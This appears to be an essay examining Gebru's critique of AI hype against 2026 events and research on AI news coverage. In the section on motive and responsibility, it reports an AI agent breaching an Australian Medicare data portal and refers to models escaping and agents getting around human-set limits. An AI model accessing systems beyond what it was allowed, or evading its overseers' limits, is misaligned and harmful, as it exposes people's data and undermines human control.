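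On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, guiding the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

These results do not make the summer's results any more novel, but they do answer the question Gebru and Bender put to their readers. In mathematics, at least, the breakthroughs were real, not just marketing. A reader who relied on the essay in September would have been badly prepared for November, and a reporter who treated the summer's announcements as signs of rapid progress would have served readers better.

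The proofs also meet much of the standard that Gebru set. She told The Paper that people who make claims about AI should publish their work with data and code, so that other researchers can test it. Anyone with the right software can check a Lean proof without trusting the company that produced it. In June she told Megha Satyanarayana of Scientific American that AI research was "corporate-driven and sloppy". One of her examples was testing models on their training data, where a model may score well because it has already seen the answers. Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, does not record any comment from Gebru on mathematics, but that fault cannot explain these results, because nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. Reporters still need to ask how much people helped, how many attempts failed and whose ideas the model used, because a Lean file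 doesn't show any of this.

### Motive and responsibility

Gebru's argument about motive, which she also made in a WIRED interview that September, does not depend on how good the models are, but the incidents do not fit it easily. She told The Paper that talk of escaped models is useful marketing and, more importantly, a way to avoid blame for poor security. If such incidents make good advertising, Meta should have been as eager as Anthropic to disclose its own, but Gebru and Bender say it was reluctant. Publicity also hurt OpenAI. After it emerged that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government had not been told until September, the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", and Australia began planning tighter rules.

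The WIRED interview drew replies from two people who are hard to describe as salesmen for AI companies. One of them, Alex Turner, had left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, a danger much closer to Gebru's concerns than to the usual fear of machines escaping control. He still ranks the risk of extinction higher. His resignation shows that someone can give up a job over one kind of harm and remain more worried about the other, though it can't explain why executives issue warnings.

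The journalist Kelsey Piper replied that AI able to improve itself would make the other harms worse. If that is right, even people who care only about surveillance, labor or pollution have a reason to ask whether self-improvement is coming, and it makes little sense to treat the two sets of concerns as competing. The argument depends on self-improvement being possible, which Gebru doubts, so she and Piper may disagree more about what the technology will do than about which harms matter.

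When The Paper asked about researchers who had left the laboratories and were warning of self-improving models, Gebru said she believed nothing from anyone who came out of those companies. She added that many of them had been caught up in a kind of fanatical faith, which is another sign in her own accounts that the fear may be sincere. Her demand for published papers and data is fair when someone claims that a model has a certain ability. It makes less sense when a former employee describes what happened inside a company, since that person usually can't publish the company's records. Gebru's own account of her departure from Google was testimony of this kind, and reporters were right to take it seriously.

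Gebru's point about corporate responsibility holds even if she is wrong about the companies' motives and their models' abilities. The more a model can do, the more reason its maker has to contain it, so a company that advertises an extraordinarily powerful system has a weaker excuse for testing it carelessly. Gebru asked The Paper whether a company whose chatbot said something dangerous to a child would argue that the chatbot, not the company, had said it. That would be a bad defense however capable the chatbot was.

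She made a similar argument about a military case that her interviewer raised. According to American media, an AI system used by the US military had mistaken an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board it when an officer discovered that the report was AI-generated and wrong. Gebru blamed both the companies that promote error-prone products for unsuitable uses and the users who act on unverified intelligence. She also said the mistake proved that the models are still stochastic parrots, but the same companies and users would be to blame even if they were not. The same kind of model can produce a valid proof and a false intelligence report, but a computer can check the proof line by line, while an officer had to catch the error in the report.

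Her low estimate of AI matters much more to her argument about what the public should ignore. If the models are only faulty products, testing, liability and ordinary security may be enough, and journalists can treat talk of losing control as a distraction. If agents increasingly get around the limits people set for them, those remedies are still necessary but may not be enough. The October disclosures and the proofs from October and November make this part of her case harder to defend.

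Some critics of hype, such as the political scientist David Karpf, grant that AI works but criticize the future its makers promise. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) objects, as Bender does, to how loosely people use the term "AI". He discusses a New York Times article in which A.J. Jacobs tried to live without AI for 48 hours and decided that he couldn't use email, because Gmail filters spam with machine learning. Karpf thinks the industry benefits when spam filters, the most advanced models and machines that do not exist are all called AI. Even if every fact in such an article is correct, readers may come away thinking that they already depend on whatever the companies plan to build next.

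Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues in *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026) that the real problem with hype is that it helps entrench AI, not that it is inaccurate. He defines hype as "speculative narratives that portray AI as transformative, inevitable, and urgently necessary". Entrenchment, in his sense, means that power and money collect in the industry, the technology spreads quickly through other sectors, and the public has little say over where it goes. He therefore thinks teaching people how AI works is the wrong remedy. He wants opponents to undermine the standing of those who spread hype and to organize for other kinds of technology.

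Gebru told The Paper that she distrusts even the phrase "slowing down AI", because it implies that AI can develop in only one direction and that the only choice is how fast. She would rather see small organizations around the world build small models for particular tasks. An AI system can't refute that preference by proving a theorem. Even if it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a country could still decide not to build its public services around it.

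Green's approach is less useful to reporters than to campaigners. Undermining a company's legitimacy is not a reporter's job, and a true story isn't bad just because OpenAI or Anthropic benefits from it. But reporters can use his definition to check what they add to the facts. "Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" is accurate, but "AI will soon run the economy, and no country can afford to wait" combines a forecast with a political demand and needs its own evidence.

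## What studies of coverage and of readers show

### Whom reporters quote

Gebru's complaint that the press relies on executives has more data behind it than her other complaints about coverage. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen and colleagues examined eight months of AI stories from six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, and 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The institute says that a third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, nearly twice as many as relied on academics. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who was the institute's director, gives 33 percent as industry's share of all individual sources. The two measures differ because an article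 that relies on an executive may also quote several critics.

Nielsen wrote in *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (Nieman Lab, 2024) that research on AI coverage suggests Gebru is "largely right". He cited his own institute's work, a Canadian report that found few critical voices in established media, and a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors of 30 studies. Most of those studies found that coverage was growing fast, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

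Most of this evidence is older than ChatGPT, and it is narrower than one might expect from 30 studies. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund point out in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) that six of the most comprehensive studies of AI news drew mainly on The New York Times. The evidence also supports only part of Gebru's critique, because if coverage was mostly positive and about business, it was deferential but can't also have been mostly about doom.

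More recent counts are mixed. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times stories from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in the commercial technology industry. Of the people mentioned, only 3.5 percent came from civil society organizations. The Times called industry sources "AI experts" but introduced a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Barakat does not give the number of articles, and the sample includes a story about a lawsuit brought by X, which had to mention a technology company. Counting quotations also doesn't show whether the reporter believed an executive or showed them to be wrong.

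*Disappointment or hype?*, a 2026 content analysis of three prominent US dailies, found cautious coverage that emphasized everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future. But stories were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. That fits Gebru's view that the choice of sources shapes the story, although reporters covering a product launch may be inclined both to call only the company and to write positively.

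Researchers at Manchester and Groningen studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that they too found more criticism than they had expected. The three papers still tended to treat AI's advance as inevitable. A story can treat it that way while criticizing every product it mentions. Such a story would be hype under Green's definition, but a count of positive and negative words would not identify it as hype.

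Quoting academics instead of executives would not remove hype either. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) argues that much of it starts with researchers, many of whom take money from technology companies. One of Thais's examples is a paper that described DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero as "superhuman" and as working "without human knowledge". The program did play at a superhuman level, but people who understood the games had designed it. Thais does not measure how much of the hype in newspapers starts with researchers, so that remains unclear.

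### Extinction, present harms and data workers in the news

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the most detailed count of the AI dangers reporters write about. The researchers collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model to identify 12,385 articles that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into seven categories. An article could fall into several categories.

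Of the American articles, 37.3 percent covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1 percent covered malicious use, and 20.2 percent covered discrimination or toxic content. Extinction falls mainly under the category "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which accounted for 20 percent. That category also includes ordinary malfunctions, so probably well under a fifth of the articles were about extinction.

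*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) counts news coverage of AI risks from 27 countries. Societal risks got the most coverage, existential risks such as extinction came second to last, and environmental risks came last. Gebru's complaint about the press therefore has some support on the environmental impact of large models, which she has warned about since the stochastic parrots paper.

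Both counts give every article equal weight, however prominently it ran. The categories are also broader than Gebru's concerns. In Allaham and colleagues' sample, right-leaning American outlets covered discrimination and toxicity more than left-leaning ones (36.1 percent of their articles, compared with 24.9 percent). But some of those articles complained that Google's Gemini drew the founding fathers as people of color, or that ChatGPT favored the left. A high figure for discrimination therefore doesn't mean that outlets were investigating the harms Gebru documented.

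The results of smaller studies depend heavily on the period and the type of article. Igor Ryazanov and his co-authors mention a study of 671 British headlines from January to May 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Only 13 percent of those headlines were about helpful or otherwise positive uses, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, which makes this coverage much gloomier than the coverage described in Brause's review. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted 74 articles by subject and put 16 under ethics, 10 under regulation and 9 under risk, the category that included warnings of extinction.

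These counts do not isolate data workers, so they can't test Gebru's claim that the press hides these workers. The available statements on that point are impressions, and they conflict. A Guardian article from September 2025, quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), said that "a great deal of attention" had already gone to people who label training data, and turned to those who check chatbots' answers. The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity wrote in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* that such workers become visible "only occasionally". A Venezuelan labeler in Colombia told the news agency AFP, "We're like ghosts," in a passage reproduced in *New Report by AFP*. She earned between 5 and 25 US cents per task.

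Researchers could settle this with fairly little effort by taking a random sample of articles about chatbots and counting how many mention the people who label data or check outputs, and how many quote one of them. They would need a separate count for warehouse staff and drivers, whom Williams and colleagues also include.

### How journalists explain the faults

Some reporters agree with Gebru about deference and attribute it to the pressure to work quickly. Sam Harnett, who covered technology for KQED in 2015, told Loewinger that he had to file stories quickly and soon found himself using the industry's terms, such as "rideshare" for a paid taxi trip. He later wrote a paper on the reporting habits of that period, such as first-person product reviews and admiring interviews with founders. The Washington Post, for example, repeated Uber's claim that its New York drivers typically made $90,000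 a year. The Federal Trade Commission later found that Uber had exaggerated drivers' earnings, and the company paid nearly $20 million.

Loewinger's guests saw the same habits in AI coverage. In April 2023 the CBS program 60 Minutes reported that a Google system had adapted on its own to Bengali, which it "was not trained to know". Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's former colleague, pointed out that Google's documents listed Bengali among the training texts. In 2024 several outlets relied on its maker's videos to report on Devin, an AI programming tool. Carl Brown, a software developer, repeated one of the tasks in 36 minutes, while timestamps in the video showed that Devin had taken more than six hours.

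Coding agents have improved a lot since then, but the reporters still had no good reason to believe the video. The investigative journalist Julia Angwin told Loewinger that journalists should assess the present and the recent past, not "call the future". Following that rule would have prevented both errors, but it would also have kept reporters from telling readers how fast the technology was likely to improve, which turned out to matter a great deal.

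Freethink's article is friendlier to the technology and mainly criticizes alarmist coverage, which it attributes to fear's ability to attract readers. A Guardian writer said that a piece on worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases. An essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, gave the more respectable reason that congratulating a company holds nobody to account.

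If these journalists are right, doom stories would appear even if no executive wanted them, and Gebru's account of the press as amplifying powerful men is incomplete. Freethink agrees with Gebru that reporters should avoid describing AI with human traits and should say who funds warnings of extinction, and it names Jaan Tallinn among the funders. But Freethink's writer blames the warnings for harsh proposals against developers, while Gebru thinks they help the companies escape regulation. The traffic figures are striking, but they are a selective sample because editors rarely report that a frightening story drew few readers.

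Newsroom rules have moved toward what Gebru wants. In August 2023 the Associated Press added guidance on AI to its Stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. Meir reports in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* that the guidance tells journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics, and not to quote company representatives on the power of their technology without checking their claims. It also warns against "focusing entirely on far-off futures" at the expense of current concerns. Meir credits the guidance to the investigative journalist Garance Burke, who had held a fellowship on AI at Stanford, and does not mention Gebru.

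The 2026 edition of the AP Stylebook has an entry on AI agents, which it describes as systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution. Journalists who use the term should explain what the agent is for, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026). So the AP discourages attributing human traits to AI but accepts that some software acts without step-by-step instructions. A comparison of stories from before and after August 2023 could show whether reporters follow the guidance.

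### Human words for software

Anthropomorphic sentences may be rarer than critics suppose. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. They used software to find sentences that describe AI as thinking, knowing or speaking. After the release, such sentences fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent of those mentioning AI, but their number rose from 190 to 1,011 because coverage had grown. The AP's guidance can't explain the fall because the AP had not yet issued it. The method misses personal pronouns and human names for products, and it counts phrases such as "the AI can learn", which may just be technical vocabulary.

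In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether anthropomorphic wording changes readers' minds. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans online and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read one of two versions of a seven- or eight-page text about either language models or recommendation systems. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harm in short scenarios. They also answered questions about jobs, safety testing, loss of control and AI's effect on society.

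The researchers compared the groups with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses, so it can support the absence of an effect as well as its presence. When they combined the results for both technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favored no difference between the two wordings, including all three measures of responsibility, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, the results for blaming the developer still favored no difference, but those for blaming the user or the AI were inconclusive.

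This result is a serious problem for Gebru's claim that describing machines in human terms shifts blame from companies to machines. The test is not quite decisive, however, because the edited texts explained how the systems work, while the questions about blame concerned separate incidents that every group read in the same words. Human terms in the explanations had little immediate effect on how readers later assigned blame. Describing a chatbot as lying in a headline might still change whom readers blame for that falsehood. Hou and colleagues also note that a small effect could build up over years of reading.

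Another 97 participants read unedited warnings of catastrophe. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favor of a change. They also had less confidence in safety testing (a factor of 36.87), although the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, and had no control group. How much these readers blamed developers barely changed, and the evidence modestly favored no change. Gebru argues that the doom narrative both advertises the product and excuses its makers. In this small group, the warnings made AI look worse and did not clearly reduce blame for its makers, but the researchers did not ask whether AI also seemed more powerful or worth buying.

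### What talk of extinction might displace

Gebru's charge of distraction could concern what readers worry about, what newspapers print or what lawmakers work on, and the best evidence is about readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw either five headlines with their opening lines, about extinction, immediate harms or benefits, or no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content differed. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter.

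Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and in the first study ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. In the third study, participants in all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

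One result fit Gebru's critique. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within the range expected by chance. The drop in the second study was most likely due to chance, but having people read five headlines once can't show what months of such coverage do. People may also rate every danger as serious but have time to act on only one.

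Hoes and Gilardi's title makes a stronger claim than their results section, which reports only that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Some people who worry about extinction went further. The LessWrong essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments did not measure news space or legislation, so they can't support that conclusion. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, still calls the matter contested. It treats the result as evidence against distraction of individuals and leaves open the effects on agendas, funding and regulators.

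In a message test from November 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 respondents. They argue that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilization. They tested which message moves people, while Hoes and Gilardi tested whether one message drives out another, so the study does not replicate that earlier work. Several of the authors work for advocacy groups that want the public to act. Even so, their finding gives some reason to doubt that extinction is the subject that grips the public.

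The best available evidence on space in the news is the change Ryazanov and colleagues measured around ChatGPT's release. The sites' average output rose from 132 to 842 articles a month, and the share using language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Two annotators read 200 sentences about danger from each period. The share describing broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one annotator's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. But sentences about particular dangers, such as fraud and abuse, also increased and contributed to the shift.

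Coverage of vague alarm and coverage of concrete harm thus grew together, because editors were publishing far more about AI. This is evidence against the idea that one crowds out the other during a boom, but it is weaker evidence about a settled newsroom with a fixed number of pages. Fraud committed with AI is also a different subject from discrimination or underpaid labor. The sample leaves out The New York Times and The Washington Post, which charge for access.

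Lawmakers' attention is the least studied, though it matters most for Gebru's argument about regulatory capture. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts politicians into three steps: politicians focus on future AI, talk of extinction causes this focus, and the focus would keep them from dealing with current harms. It finds the claim "largely unsupported" because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction.

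That answer is weaker than the experimental one, because both kinds of attention can grow even if one would have grown faster without the other. Karen Hao describes senators turning from copyright and jobs to the possibility of AI systems escaping, a shift that such an overview can miss, but her account covers a single hearing. Researchers could code the transcripts of many hearings for the minutes spent on each subject, and check whether questions about present harms become less common just after a burst of news about extinction.

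### Whether the press ignores Gebru or favors her

Gebru complains that admiring coverage drowns out the industry's critics. An April 2023 article in Pirate Wires, a publication that complains of an "anti-tech press", claimed nearly the opposite. It said the press loved no AI ethicist more than Gebru, and that she had come to dominate most media perspectives on AI safety. The article gives no figures.

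Both complaints could be true, since reporters could call Gebru more often than any other critic and still give critics as a group little room. In Barakat's figures, a third of quotations come from people outside the technology industry, including officials and academics who are not critics. Pirate Wires' stronger claim, that she dominates the discussion, is hard to reconcile with those figures, though Barakat's sample dates from a year later and comes from one newspaper.

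The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often British and American news outlets mentioned prominent AI academics. According to a summary by Ryazanov and colleagues, ten scholars received 70 percent of the attention, and women made up only 6 percent of the sample. A similar count could test Gebru's critique more directly by tracking mentions of Gebru, Bender, Yudkowsky and other critics alongside executives such as Altman and Amodei, month by month since 2020.

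A study of this coverage would have to separate articles that quote Gebru about AI from those that merely mention her departure from Google, and record whether she set the subject or was responding to someone else's announcement. It would also have to count companies separately, because much coverage of the industry names no individual. In 2025, OpenAI accounted for 22 percent of company-level AI coverage in 500 leading outlets, compared with 4 percent for Anthropic, according to Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. If Gebru received far more coverage than other ethicists but far less than Altman, Pirate Wires would be right that she is the press's favorite ethicist, and she would be right that reporters listen most to industry leaders like him.
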